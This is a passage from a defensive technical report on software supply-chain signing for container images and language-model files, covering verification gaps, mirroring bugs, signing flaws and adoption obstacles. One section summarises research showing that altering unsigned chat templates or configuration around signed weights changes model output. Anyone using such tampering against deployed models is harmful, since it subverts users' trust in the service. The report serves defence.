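
None of these surveys reports how many organisations enforce signature checks. The closest figure is JFrog's finding that 58% enforce security controls on outside components at a central registry. But JFrog's examples of these controls are blocking, scanning and approval, so a company that scans its downloads for known flaws would count even if it never checked a signature.

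### What is known about internal registries

No direct measurement of signing or verification in internal registries appears to be public. Companies that host registries for others are in the best position to make one. JFrog's hosted platform held 18.2 billion artifacts at the end of 2025, about 5.9 billion of them in Docker repositories, but its published figures on signing come from its survey rather than a count of those artifacts.

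Outsiders can't use Sigstore's public log to find out how often companies sign images and models, because companies can sign without leaving an entry there. Even a complete count of signatures wouldn't show how often they are verified. Verification happens in clusters and on individual machines, so the best record of it would be in the settings and logs of the programs that check the signatures.

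The surveys suggest that somewhat under half of organisations sign at least some of their images and that a small minority sign all of them. These are rough, self-reported estimates from samples that vendors chose. The best available evidence on verification before deployment is still one organisation in 13, and there is no usable figure for enforcement.

Even less is known about models, although many companies now store them. Just over half of JFrog's respondents said they mainly use AI models by hosting them themselves, and the number of Hugging Face artifacts on JFrog's platform rose from 12,750 to 43,823 in a year. Asked how their organisations control which models staff use, 55% reported an automated list of approved models and 41% a list that staff maintain by hand. Such a list can include a model's name and version, but unless it also includes a digest or an approved signer, staff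 can't use it to detect that somebody has changed the weights.

DigiCert asked what respondents sign besides containers, and its answer options included applications, scripts, mobile apps, firmware and infrastructure settings, but not models. The only measured signing rate for models therefore comes from signed commits on Hugging Face, a public site, and the data predate OMS.

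## How can a signed image or model still be replaced or altered unnoticed?

Even if the company signs every build of the ranker and every release of its language model, a replacement can still run when no machine checks the signature or when the check covers less than the company thinks. The known cases come mostly from public registries, software advisories and bug reports. Several of the bug reports concern Red Hat's Quay and OpenShift, which organisations use to run their own registries and clusters.

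### Nobody checks the signature

A company can start signing artifacts with one change to the build pipeline, but it needs a signature check on every cluster, server and notebook that runs them. If it never adds those checks, nothing will look wrong. At DockerCon 2023, a speaker from Docker noted that publishers sign everything in Maven Central and then asked who verifies those signatures.

If a company signs its images but its machines don't check the signatures, an intruder can overwrite "ranker:prod" and the machines will download and run the replacement. The genuine signature stays in the registry with the old build, where an investigator might find it weeks later.

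Without a signature check, other faults also go unnoticed. If the signing job breaks or a copy job starts dropping signatures, the artifacts still run and nobody gets an error message. The fix is to verify each artifact at the point where it runs and block it if verification fails.

### The policy accepts any signer

Verifying a signature made with an ordinary key requires a public key, so somebody has to decide whose signature to trust. Early versions of Cosign let users skip that decision for keyless signatures, because they could verify one without specifying an expected signer. Since version 2.0, according to Sigstore's *Cosign 2.0 released*, users have had to specify both the signer's identity and the login service that issued it.

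That requirement applies to Cosign's own command, not to policies that administrators write for other tools. A bug report from March 2026, Red Hat's *Quay 3.17 Org Mirror should preserve image signatures(Cosign, Notary, etc.)*, includes a sample Kyverno policy named "require-cosign-signature". The policy is in enforcement mode and specifies Sigstore's public log but no signer, so a team that copied it could accept an image signed by a stranger. The sample illustrates a different problem and may omit the signer for brevity.

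An administrator can repair such a policy by adding the release pipeline's name and login service to it. An engineer can then test the policy by signing a harmless image with a personal account and trying to deploy it; the cluster should reject the image.

### Signatures lost in copying

Cosign stores a signature apart from its image, so a copy job can leave the signature behind. Sigstore's *Registry Support* explains that in the older format, the registry has no record that the two belong together, so it keeps the signature even when somebody deletes the image. Referrers link the two in the registry, but the copying program still has to request the list of signatures.

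Quay can mirror images, copying them on a schedule from another registry into an internal one. According to the bug report, Quay's mirroring code always ran its copying program with an option that removes signatures, and administrators had no setting to change this. The release notes for version 3.17 confirm part of this, listing as a known limitation that organisation-level mirroring, which copies a whole group of repositories, doesn't copy Cosign signatures (Red Hat, 2026). Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:22465* doesn't list this bug among the fixes in June's version 3.17.2. Version 3.18 has since come out (Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:48085*), so a company that uses Quay should test the version it has.

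Singapore's Government Technology Agency asked Red Hat for an option to mirror signatures, especially Cosign's, because its Quay registry copied only the images and the agency relies on signed images. The request shows that a real organisation lost its signatures this way, but not that anyone exploited the loss.

If a mirror doesn't hold the images' signatures, a cluster that enforces signatures refuses every image from it, including the good ones. If the administrators respond by exempting the mirror from the check, an intruder who can write to the mirror can then replace any image there unnoticed.

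The bug report contains an argument against having the company sign the copies itself. The company doesn't have the vendor's private key, so its own signature can't prove that the vendor built the image. A keyless signature can't be recreated either, because the signer has discarded the key. This is right about origin, but the company's signature can still be useful if the copy job verifies the vendor's signature and then signs the copy under its own identity. Servers can then tell that the image passed that check, but they depend on the security of the copy job, while the original signature would let them check the vendor's approval directly.

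Cosign has a command that copies an image together with its signatures. Debian's *cosign_copy.md* shows that the command can also copy the signatures alone, which helps when the images are already in the mirror. Red Hat engineers noted that one widely used copying library copies Cosign signatures only if this is enabled for both the source and the destination. One of them also suspected that, for images built for several processor types, the library copied only the signatures on the index and the Intel version. If so, a test on an Intel server would pass, but an Arm server would find no signature.

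Verification can fail even after a correct copy. In OpenShift 4.20, a tester copied an image and its signature to a mirror and confirmed with two tools that the signature had arrived. The cluster still refused the image from the mirror but accepted the same image from the original address. Red Hat's *Sigstore signatures failed to be checked on mirror repos for disconnected environments* records the fault, which the company has since fixed. Refusing a valid image is safer than accepting an altered one, but faults like this give administrators a reason to turn the check off.

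The Kubernetes project no longer needs to copy its signatures to every region. Its public registry sends each user to the nearest of 22 regional stores, and verification used to fail in any region without the signature. A job therefore copied missing signatures to every region every two hours on weekdays. Each run made thousands of requests, and some failed when they hit the stores' rate limits. The registry now sends all signature requests to one region and still serves images from the nearest (Kubernetes, 2026). A signature is only a few kilobytes, so the longer distance hardly matters.

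If that one region goes down, nobody can verify images from the registry. The new routing also recognises signatures by their old ".sig" and ".att" tags, so a company that copies the design but uses Cosign 3's default format will need a different routing rule.

Mirrors can also keep images that the company thinks it has removed. If somebody deletes the flawed March build of the ranker from the main registry, Quay's organisation-level mirror still serves its copy. According to Red Hat's release notes, an administrator has to delete that copy separately. Until then, a deployment that refers to the March build can still pull it from the mirror.

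### Publishing before signing

Many build pipelines push an image and then sign it. If the pipeline fails between those two steps, users can already download an image that has no signature.

Mikhalev (2026), in *Docker Hub Immutable Tags*, describes how this happened to a public image containing kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line tool. Mikhalev had turned on immutable tags, which nobody can overwrite or delete once they are on Docker Hub, as Docker explains. The purpose was to stop anyone from ever moving a published version. On 26 September 2026 the release went wrong in this order:

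1. A build from the main branch published the release's source code as an image, with a tag that identified the exact commit.
2. Minutes later, the version tag in the source repository triggered a second build of the same commit, which produced an image with a different digest.
3. The pipeline pushed the new image to Docker Hub under five tags, including the version number.
4. It then tried to move the commit's tag to the new image, and Docker Hub refused because that tag was immutable.
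5. The run stopped and skipped the signature, the build attestation and the vulnerability scan.

Cosign can sign an existing digest at any time, so that image could still be signed, although Mikhalev writes that nobody will ever be able to verify it because one of its tags is immutable and will always point to the unsigned build. Somebody would first have to establish that the image in the registry is the one the build produced, and a late signature wouldn't replace the attestation that the failed run should have made.

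Mikhalev's first fix changed which tags each build pushes. Five weeks later the pipeline published another unsigned image, this time without a tag conflict. The underlying fault was the order of the steps, and the immutable tag was only one of many things that could interrupt them. An expired credential or a login service outage could also interrupt them in an internal registry.

A cluster that enforces signatures will refuse an unsigned release, so somebody will notice, but a cluster that only logs failed signature checks will run it. If broken builds produce unsigned releases every few weeks, staff may get used to them and mistake an intruder's replacement for another broken build.

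A safer pipeline signs before it publishes:

build → push without a release tag → scan → sign → verify → move "prod"

This works because Cosign signs the digest, not the tag. If any step fails, "prod" still points to the last build that passed every step.

### Checking in the build but not at deployment

A pipeline may verify the outside image on which it builds the ranker, or check its own new signature before release. Both checks are useful, but they apply only to the content at that moment:

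| Time | Event | Does a check take place? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The pipeline builds, signs and verifies the ranker | Yes |
| 10:05 | The pipeline moves "prod" to the new build | No |
| 15:00 | An intruder moves "prod" to another image | No |
| 15:10 | A new machine downloads and runs "ranker:prod" | No |

The pipeline's records will show a successful verification that day, which could mislead an investigator.

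An early check may also fail entirely. Quay's mirroring page has an "Accept Unsigned Images" checkbox, and if an administrator leaves it unticked, Quay should copy only signed images. Red Hat's *Repository Mirroring mirrors image without signature without selecting "Accept Unsigned Images" checkbox*, a customer-support report on version 3.15, describes Quay copying unsigned images anyway. A company that relied on this setting alone could have unsigned images in its internal registry without knowing it.

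The fix is to verify the image again when the cluster starts it. Kyverno provides a sample policy, set to enforcement mode, that refuses to run any image without a signed statement of how it was built. The policy applies to every image in the cluster, including those from outside suppliers, so a company that adopts it must first find out which images lack this statement.

### Signing the weights but not the files around them

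A signature check at deployment detects changes only to what the signature covers. If the training team signs only the language model's weights, the signature stays valid when somebody edits the chat template, the configuration, or the code that loads the model and formats its answers. Any of these edits can change the service's behaviour.

In August 2026, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* showed, in tests on fifteen language and vision-language models, that changing only the files around the weights was enough to change the final output. In the main test, on five recent deployments, the altered behaviour appeared in 91% to 100% of cases without any defence, and in 75% to 82% when the weights were signed but the surrounding files were not.

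The decrease probably shouldn't count in favour of partial signing, because the signatures didn't cover the files the researchers changed. The paper attributes results below 100% to how programs format, read or filter the output.

Signing and checking the whole bundle makes a change to any part of it detectable. The paper's case for this rests on sound reasoning about how signatures work, not on measurements. The verifier must also check that the signature comes from the expected signer, because someone who repackages a model can sign the altered bundle under another name.

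For the company, the "whole bundle" is spread over several places:

| Part of the model service | Where it might be | What covers it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, tokenizer and configuration | The model's folder | The OMS signature |
| Chat template | The model's folder | The OMS signature, unless the signer excluded it |
| Serving software and start-up script | The container image | The image's signature |
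| A different template or system prompt | The deployment file | Neither signature |
| A script that edits the answers | A separate file bucket | Neither signature |

The company can move the last two items into the signed image or the model's folder. If they change too often for that, it can sign them separately and have the start-up script check them. The script should also refuse any setting that loads a template from an unsigned location.

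The paper proposes supplementing signing with a check while the service is running. Before each use, a small program compares the template and its code with a trusted digest and records which version handled the request. This requires a clean reference copy. The comparison rules need care, because strict rules block harmless formatting changes and loose rules may miss meaningful ones.

### Converting a model after signing

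Even a signature on the whole bundle stops matching when somebody converts the model. The most common conversion is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A typical 4-bit method divides the weights into small blocks. It stores a scale for each block and a whole number from 0 to 15, called a code, for each weight. Leaving aside an offset that some formats add:

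weight ≈ scale × code

The company's language model would shrink from 140 GB to about 35 GB plus the scales.

On public hubs, quantised copies of a model usually come from someone other than the original publisher. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether an outsider could confirm that such a copy was made from the original. The test is to repeat the conversion and compare the two files bit by bit. Of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models, 198 had suitable files.

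None of the 198 GGUF files came with enough information to rebuild it exactly. For 148, an outsider could obtain full-precision weights and any calibration data, although the weights were sometimes those of a parent model. All 198 lacked a record of the build environment, meaning the exact version of the conversion program and how it was compiled. GGUF has no field for this information, so the files were bound to fail that part of the test. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the publishers' written descriptions. Nineteen included the program's release, but none included the compiler or processor type.

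A missing record doesn't make a file impossible to reproduce. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of four models from one publisher:

| Information used | Exact matches on x86 processors | Exact matches on Arm processors |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher's files and description | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus two missing build details | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

One missing detail was the recipe, which sets how many bits each part of the model gets. A "4-bit" file uses more bits for some parts, and the publisher's choice of parts often differed from the program's standard one. A verifier can read that choice from the finished file and copy it. Liu and Tsai rebuilt all 23 published versions of one model, and every one matched when they used the publisher's recipes, compared with none under the standard recipes.

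The other detail was a compiler setting that determines whether the processor calculates a × b + c in two steps or one. In two steps, it rounds the product and then the sum. In one step, it rounds only the final result. If the processor kept just two significant digits, the difference could look like this:

two steps: 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, which rounds to 1.2, and 1.2 − 1.2 = 0

one step: 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2 = 0.01

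Real processors keep many more digits, but a tiny difference can still change the scale chosen for a block, and therefore the stored codes. As a result, two honest people can convert the same model and get different files.

The one file that failed on both kinds of processor came from an older release of the conversion program, which was tailored to whatever machine compiled it. Liu and Tsai couldn't work out which machine the publisher had used. Two more files failed only on Arm, because blocks of zeros had different stored codes but the same values.

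Many conversions also use calibration data, which are statistics from running the model on sample text. Liu and Tsai recalculated these statistics from the same text and got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the converted model's 335 parts. A verifier therefore needs the publisher's calibration file and a digest to identify it.

The publisher of the quantised file could simply sign it, but that wouldn't solve the problem:

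original's signature: the training team released W

converted file's signature: the converter released Q

still unproven: Q is the result of converting W

Someone who converts a signed model can alter it during conversion and sign the result with a valid signature. The signature correctly identifies who made the file, but it can't show that the file is a faithful conversion of the signed original. To establish that, somebody has to repeat the conversion and get the same file.

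Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a list of everything that went into the conversion: the digest of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the build environment, and other files such as the tokenizer and chat template. Independent parties could then repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log, so most users wouldn't have to repeat it themselves.

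The method works best if every untampered conversion gives the same file, because otherwise a mismatch could come from either rounding or tampering. Turning off the one-step calculation removed the rounding differences between the machines in the study. In the one model checked for quality, the error measure rose by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. In September 2026, llama.cpp, the conversion program, still didn't turn the calculation off by default.

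The study covers one program and a few families of public models. Repeating a conversion also can't reveal a fault in the original weights, because even an untampered conversion preserves the fault.

A company that converts its own model is in a better position because it controls both steps. Its conversion job can record the inputs in a signed attestation. A second machine can then repeat the conversion, and the company can release the file only if the two digests match. An intruder would have to compromise both machines to get an altered file through. The company can also quantise somebody else's model this way, starting from the signed original.

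### Faults in the signing and verifying software

All these repairs depend on the verifying software working correctly. On 22 November 2026 the security company Chainguard reported a serious flaw in Sigstore that made it possible to bypass the ten-minute limit on keyless certificates. An attacker with one stolen login token could make valid signatures indefinitely, according to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, which disclosed the flaw on 3 December. If the token belonged to the ranker's pipeline, verifiers would have accepted the attacker's images as the pipeline's own.

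Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for their Go, Rust and Python software on the day of the report. A company has to install them wherever it verifies keyless signatures. Admission controllers and other tools often include their own copy of Sigstore's code, so updating Cosign alone may not be enough.

Cosign had at least three verification flaws in 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) describes the first, from January, which let Cosign accept a log entry that belonged to a different artifact. An attacker needed a stolen key or identity to exploit the flaw, but could then hide their signature from anyone monitoring the log. Debian's *CVE-2026-22703* lists 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 as the fixed versions.

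The April flaw concerned attestations for ordinary files. Cosign could report "Verified OK" for an attestation that was unreadable or of the wrong type, according to OSV's *Cosign's verify-blob-attestation reports false positive when payload parsing fails* (2026). If the company required a signed test report for its language model, a signed statement about something else might have passed. Versions 2.6.3 and 3.0.6 fixed this.

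The third flaw affected signed files with an older type of bundle. Docker's *GHSA-fx35-mq7g-6g98* explains that Cosign could ignore the required signer and accept a signature from someone else. Container images were not affected, but model files that a company signed directly with Cosign could have been. Version 3.1.3 fixes the flaw, and NewReleases' *github sigstore/cosign v2.6.5* confirms that the older series also received the fix.

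Flaws like these can survive because developers mostly test whether good artifacts pass, and a verifier that accepts everything would pass those tests. In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) measured this problem in a verifier Hill had written for bundles of evidence about AI agents. Hill removed each of the 112 places where the program refuses a bundle, one at a time, and ran all the tests after each removal. The tests still passed for 75 of them. A set of 16 altered bundles, which Hill had made to prove that the verifier could refuse, detected only 10 of the removals.

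Fixing four known faults and adding tests for them barely improved the results, with the tests then catching 39 of 119 removals. After Hill wrote tests for the individual refusals, the tests caught 112 of 119, and later all 146 in a larger version of the program. These results come from one developer's own software, so the figures don't apply to Cosign. But Hill points to a similar 2022 flaw in Cosign, which let it report success when an image had a valid attestation but none of the type the user had asked for. The April 2026 flaw closely resembles it.

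A company can apply Hill's approach to its own registry and clusters by trying artifacts that each have one thing wrong:

| Test | Correct result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy an unsigned image | The cluster refuses it | Nothing checks signatures at deployment, or the check only logs failures |
| Deploy an image with an employee's personal signature | The cluster refuses it | The policy accepts any signer |
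| Attach the ranker's signature to a different image and deploy that | The cluster refuses it | The verifier doesn't compare digests |
| Deploy a properly signed image from the mirror | The image runs | The copy job loses signatures |
| Make the signing step fail during a release | "prod" stays on the old build | The pipeline publishes before it signs |
| Change the chat template in the model's folder, then in the deployment file | The server refuses to load the model both times | The signatures cover only part of the model service |
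| Supply a signed attestation of the wrong type | The verifier rejects it | The verifier or its policy doesn't check the type |

An update can introduce a new fault, so the tests are worth repeating after each update. The tests would not have exposed the Sigstore certificate flaw, which depended on an unusual combination of two parts of the system. To guard against such flaws, the company has to follow the security advisories for its signing software and install the fixes quickly.

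## Why do organisations leave their internal registries unsigned?

No published study appears to have asked companies with unsigned internal registries why they don't sign. The nearest evidence is the 18 industry interviews that Kalu and colleagues published in 2024, but every interviewee's organisation already signed its final products. The interviewees described obstacles that their organisations had at least partly overcome. A company that gave up early would not be in the sample, so the interviews may understate how hard signing is for a typical company.

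| Obstacle | Interviewees, out of 18 | Organisations, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Managing keys | 10 | 9 |
| Compatibility with other systems | 6 | 6 |
| Nobody verifies the signatures | 6 | 5 |
| Lack of expertise | 5 | 4 |
| Running the process across teams | 4 | 4 |
| Lack of resources | 3 | 3 |
| No incentive from management | 2 | 2 |

The questions were open-ended, so each number shows how many people raised an obstacle. It doesn't show how serious the obstacle was.

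### Replacing a key

Companies have to guard the private key, but distributing the public key is also a problem. One interviewee said that signing at earlier teams had failed partly because of how they made the public key available. Every cluster and server that checks signatures needs a copy, so changing the key affects all of them.

Suppose the company signs all its images with one key, K1, and wants to replace it with K2:

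1. An administrator adds K2 to every verifier, so that all of them accept both keys.
2. The build system starts signing with K2.
3. The company waits until no machine needs an image signed only with K1, or signs those images again with K2.
4. An administrator removes K1 from every verifier.

If the build system switches to K2 before every cluster has it, the clusters without it refuse every new build. If the administrator removes K1 too early, a service that has run for months may be unable to restart. Ping Identity tells customers to verify each of its container images with the public key that matches the private key used to sign it. If someone steals K1, a company can't keep accepting it during the third step, so it has to quickly re-sign all its good images.

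Certificates avoid most of this work because verifiers hold only the root certificate, and keyless signing leaves no long-lived key to replace. In their later study of Sigstore's usability, Kalu and colleagues interviewed 17 people. Six were on teams that had used no signing tool before Sigstore, and eight praised its ease of use.

In return, the company depends on more services and takes on new duties. Sigstore's *Threat Model* tells users to audit the transparency log, monitor how their identities are used, and protect every signing account with two-factor login. Only one interviewee complained about the effort of monitoring the log, perhaps because few organisations do it; the researchers noticed that interviewees hardly mentioned monitoring. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes improvements to rekor-monitor, which notifies software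 maintainers of new signing events, but someone still has to read the notifications and recognise any signature the company didn't make.

### Fitting signing into existing systems

Verification can fail if the build system, the registry, the copy jobs or the cluster mishandles a signature. Four of the six interviewees who reported compatibility problems had trouble combining newer signing tools with older systems. One said that teams with an established method want proof that the new one is much more secure. Another interviewee's company builds software for several platforms, each of which changes its signing requirements separately. A third doubted that vulnerability scanners would detect signing problems. If they don't, a company's usual security reports won't show that its images are unsigned.

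Datadog built its own signing system because the open tools of the time didn't meet its requirements. By December 2024, Chen thought tools such as Cosign and Notation would probably suit most organisations. Organisations that adopt them still have to keep several programs compatible. Some verifiers can't find signatures stored in the format Cosign 3 uses, and only upgraded clients can verify entries in the second version of Sigstore's log, according to Sigstore.

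### Expertise, many teams and limited resources

Five interviewees said signing takes expertise that they felt most engineers lack. Someone who configures it needs to understand digests, certificates and identities well enough to notice when a check passes for the wrong reason. One interviewee said most developers don't want to think about this and are happy if they see a green tick. Another said that signing methods had become more sophisticated, and that many smaller teams had decided they couldn't manage them.

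The four interviewees who had trouble running the process across teams all worked for large organisations. One had spoken to three teams that day and found that each used a different signing process. If 20 teams each sign with their own key and ten clusters have to accept every key, the company has 200 entries to keep correct, and each new team adds ten more.

The three interviewees who mentioned resources meant money, time and engineering effort. One works for a company that signs hundreds of container images a day, and said building a pipeline to handle them took "a pretty significant engineering effort".

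Datadog reduced the work for its teams by creating a central signing service. Chen writes that changing every build job on every branch to sign images directly would have taken too long. Instead, each job sends a request to the service, which gets the signature from a key store and puts it in the registry. Only the service can use the key, and its logs record which job requested each signature. Datadog could also improve the service later without changing the build jobs again.

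With this design, a small team of experts has to run a service that every build depends on. If the service uses a single key for all teams, the signature alone doesn't show which team built an image. Verifiers must also compare image names, or one team's image could pass as another's. A company on AWS can avoid running its own service by using Amazon's automatic signing, which signs whatever an authorised account pushes.

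Some organisations may reasonably decide not to sign. Chen advises that signing probably isn't worth the effort for a company that runs few containers and builds images in only a few places. Companies that keep all their code in one repository, or use the same build tools everywhere, have less to change when they adopt signing.

### Why Sigstore's public services suit internal images less well

An open-source project can use Sigstore's public services without running anything itself. Its code, its releases and often its developers' names are already public, so a public log entry reveals little. A company with an internal registry has more information to keep private, may sign far more often, and may run machines that can't reach the internet.

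In the Sigstore usability study, six of the 17 interviewees reported constraints from the transparency log. Six reported performance problems or rate limits, although the paper's breakdown lists only five people (four for rate limits and one for slow responses). The interviewees were largely the same people as in the general study of signing.

Privacy was the main concern about the log, and five of the six people who reported constraints raised it. A build pipeline's name can reveal an unannounced product. One interviewee supported the log in principle but said companies must be "careful who it's transparent to". Another, whose organisation signs with the older tool PGP, gave privacy as a reason for not adopting Sigstore.

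A company can keep its entries private by signing with an ordinary key and turning off logging, but then it has to manage the key. Some companies can pay a supplier to keep signing private. Teleport's *sigstore attestation*, documentation for an access-control product, explains that GitHub Enterprise customers can sign from private repositories. GitHub then uses an internal copy of Fulcio and replaces Rekor with its own timestamp authority. The customer depends on GitHub for signing and has no public log to check for misuse.

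Rate limits matter more to companies that build many images. If a company has 400 images that share a base image, fixing a flaw in the base may cause the build system to rebuild all 400 within minutes and request 400 signatures. One interviewee doubted that the public service could provide as many signatures as their company needed. The study doesn't give a figure for the limit, but complaints came mostly from medium and large organisations. Kalu and colleagues suggest that build jobs space out their requests and retry after a refusal. This takes little work, but it delays releases, including urgent security fixes.

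Three interviewees had trouble using Rekor, Sigstore's signature log, in isolated networks. One hadn't adopted it, mainly because the company's isolated systems couldn't check that a signature was in the log. Sigstore's bundles now allow this check offline, but signing through the public services still requires a connection. A company can sign on a connected network and copy the image and its bundle to the isolated one, or run private signing services inside the isolated network.

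Verifiers on isolated networks also need updates. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that Sigstore starts a new log each year. Connected clients can fetch the new log's public key automatically, but somebody has to carry it into an isolated network. If nobody does, verifiers there can't check images whose signatures are in the new log.

Four of the 17 interviewees' organisations didn't use Sigstore, mostly for organisational reasons. Two used internal tools and worried about the security risk of relying on an outside one. One of those two also had a policy that discouraged open-source software. All four still signed with other tools, so reasons for avoiding Sigstore don't fully explain why a registry is unsigned.

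### Running private signing services

A company can avoid the public log and its rate limits by running Sigstore's services itself. Only two of the 17 interviewees had managed this. Three complained about the documentation for private instances, and two about the infrastructure and its cost. One said the community was too small to help a company deploy Fulcio on its own premises.

Stacklok's tutorial *Sigstore the Hard Way* shows that a full installation needs Cosign, Fulcio, Rekor, a login service and a second log that records certificates. Each has its own settings, and verifiers need the right certificates and keys to trust them.

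The public instance gives an idea of the staff involved. Anderson (2023), in *Running Sigstore as a Managed Service*, describes engineers from several companies who take turns to be on call. They try changes on a separate staging copy first and practise handling failures every month. Automated tests on two cloud providers repeatedly request a certificate, sign a file and check that the log has recorded it. The team aims for the service to be available 99.5% of the time, which still allows about 44 hours of downtime a year:

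0.005 × 365 × 24 = 43.8 hours

An internal signing service needs less capacity than a public one, but an outage can still stop the company's releases. In the Efficient Ops blog post *Building a One‑Person PCI DSS Image‑Signing Service*, one person who ran signing for a private registry describes a 17.5-hour outage caused partly by a misconfigured Rekor service.

Yahoo found a cheaper design for its internal registry, which receives about 5,000 new images on an average day. Mahendrakar and Kadakia (2024), in *Scaling Up Supply Chain Security*, explain that Yahoo wanted keyless signing but didn't want to run Fulcio or Rekor. It already had an internal certificate authority, Athenz, and a second one would have complicated the system. Running Rekor at scale would also have put a growing load on a database, and a transparency log seemed less important for images that never left the company. So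 Yahoo kept only what keyless signing needs:

1. It set up a timestamp authority.
2. It extended Athenz so that each build job can identify itself and receive a signing certificate that lasts 15 minutes.
3. It added a Cosign command to the build process, with logging turned off.
4. It wrote its own admission controller to verify the certificate, the timestamp and the identity of the build job.

Mahendrakar and Kadakia say the certificate step may be the hardest, unless a company already has a certificate authority that can recognise its build jobs. Yahoo had one, but its engineers still spent several months contributing to Sigstore. They or their collaborators added missing connection options to Cosign, fixed faults in the timestamp and certificate software, and helped complete Cosign's support for certificates from authorities other than Fulcio. Other companies can now use these improvements.

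Yahoo's design has no transparency log to record signatures. If an intruder takes over a build job's identity and signs an image, the company has to find the signature in its registry or in the records of Athenz and the timestamp authority. Someone with administrator access to those systems might be able to alter the evidence. Mahendrakar and Kadakia judged that a log added only marginal benefits over a timestamp authority. That is reasonable if the company mainly fears outsiders, but less so if it fears its own administrators.

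Running a log has become easier since then. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* describes a redesign that stores the log as tiles, small static files that cost less to host than the live database they replace. A company that rejected Rekor because of its database could reconsider, although it would have to upgrade its signing and verifying software. Red Hat's commercial version of Sigstore also reduces the work, but requires a subscription.

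### Moving the difficulty from keys to policies

A keyless policy replaces one public key with several settings: the login service, the accepted identity, the certificate authority and the source of the signing time. A correctly signed image can fail verification if any of them is wrong.

In their 2026 study of five families of signing tools, Kalu and colleagues classified 2,965 of about 3,900 GitHub issues as usability problems, meaning that a user had trouble completing a task. The researchers then labelled the parts of the system involved, and one issue could have several labels. The last column in this table is calculated from their counts:

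| Part of the system | Issues | Share of all 5,722 labels | Share of the 2,965 usability issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tools | 1,110 | 19.4% | 37% |
| Policy and configuration | 847 | 14.8% | 29% |
| Login and permissions | 495 | 8.7% | 17% |
| Signing | 407 | 7.1% | 14% |
| Verification | 390 | 6.8% | 13% |

Policy and configuration ranked second among 12 categories, and verification ranked seventh. Verification was more prominent in the image-signing tools, accounting for 17.5% of the labels for Cosign and 12.4% for Notation.

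Two users reported these new difficulties even though neither had lost or mishandled a key. One, using Notation, received a generic error message when verification failed and had to turn on debugging output to find that the certificate named the wrong identity. The other couldn't log in with OpenPubKey, another keyless tool, because the computer's clock was three minutes off.

The researchers conclude that these tools shift the difficulty rather than remove it. The shift is the better supported part of that conclusion, because the study didn't count issues for older tools such as PGP in the same way and so can't show whether the total difficulty has fallen. Nearly half the issues concern HashiCorp Vault, a general store for passwords and keys that many people use for purposes other than signing. A language model labelled most of the issues, and on a test set it agreed with human coders about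 which parts were affected between two-thirds and three-quarters of the time.

The problems may be getting less common. Reports about Cosign fell by almost 4% a month between November 2021 and November 2025, and reports about verification fell by about 3% a month across all the tools, though reports about OpenPubKey rose by about 4% a month. Better software could explain the declines, but so could fewer new users or a change in where people ask for help.

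Kalu and colleagues recommend error messages that name the failed condition and tools that test a policy before deployment. Until such tools are common, a company can have a small team write the policy for all its clusters and test it on images that should pass and images that should fail. Other teams don't need to learn the details, but they have to wait for the small team to update the policy whenever a pipeline is renamed.

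### Building a verifier that can keep up

Verification also takes engineering work at a large company. Block, a financial technology company, checks signatures when a workload enters one of its Kubernetes clusters. Each check must fetch a signature from Amazon's registry and contact Amazon's key service. Block's *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* explains that one change can create many workloads within seconds. Without caching, the checks could exceed Amazon's rate limits and stop deployments.

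Suppose the ranker restarts on 500 machines, and each copy runs beside a small helper program from a second image. The verifier receives 1,000 requests to check an image, but there are only two different images:

500 machines × 2 images = 1,000 checks

1,000 checks − 2 different images = 998 repeats

Block caches its results for an hour to avoid most repeat checks. It checks all the images in a request in parallel, because Kubernetes refuses the workload if the verifier takes longer than ten seconds. The verifier also has to distinguish a bad signature from a network fault. It caches the refusal of an unsigned image, but if it also cached a brief network fault, it would keep refusing a good image for an hour after the network recovered.

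Block considered buying a product, but the supplier would have charged for every machine in Block's clusters, and a second admission controller would have added a possible point of failure. Block instead added signature checks to the controller it already used to enforce other security rules. This saved licence fees, but Block's engineers now have to maintain the code. A smaller company can use Kyverno or Sigstore's controller without writing its own, but it still has to test whether the controller can handle a large rollout.

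### Why models may be harder

No first-hand account of why a company left its internal model registry unsigned appears to be public, so the reasons below are inferences from how teams train and store models.

One likely reason is that training produces many files that nobody intends to release. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes training pipelines that continuously produce intermediate results, which experiment trackers store along with each run's settings. Some checkpoints later move into a model registry. If a training run saves a checkpoint every hour for 30 days, it produces 720, of which perhaps one is deployed. The training team may see no reason to sign the other 719, and it may not know which one it will deploy until the run is over.

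File size probably explains less than it seems to. At the earlier estimate of 70 seconds to hash the 140 GB of weights, signing all 720 checkpoints would take:

720 × 70 seconds = 50,400 seconds = 14 hours

That is about 2% of a 30-day run, and another machine could do the hashing while training continues. A full training checkpoint is larger because it also contains the optimiser state needed to resume training. Checks at start-up are likely to be the bigger problem because they make users wait.

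Researchers may also work outside the company's release process. An engineer who changes a ranking service has to go through the build system, where a central team can add a signing step, but a researcher may start a training job from a notebook and copy the best checkpoint into a shared folder. There may then be no pipeline identity to put in a signing certificate, and a signature under the researcher's own identity wouldn't show that the model had passed any tests.

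Teams may also be unsure who should sign. The training team knows which files belong to the model, and a platform team runs the registry. Signing is extra work for the training team, but the deployment team gets the protection, along with any start-up delay from checking signatures. Each team could reasonably expect another to take responsibility.

Research on public models offers some indirect support. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, a 2026 study of Hugging Face, found that both producers and users of models linked resistance to provenance records with extra work. Those records list a model's components and origins and are not signatures, but signing also adds a step. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes developers who write working code that loads a model without checking its identity or integrity. If a company's staff copy such code into internal projects,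 those projects won't check signatures either.

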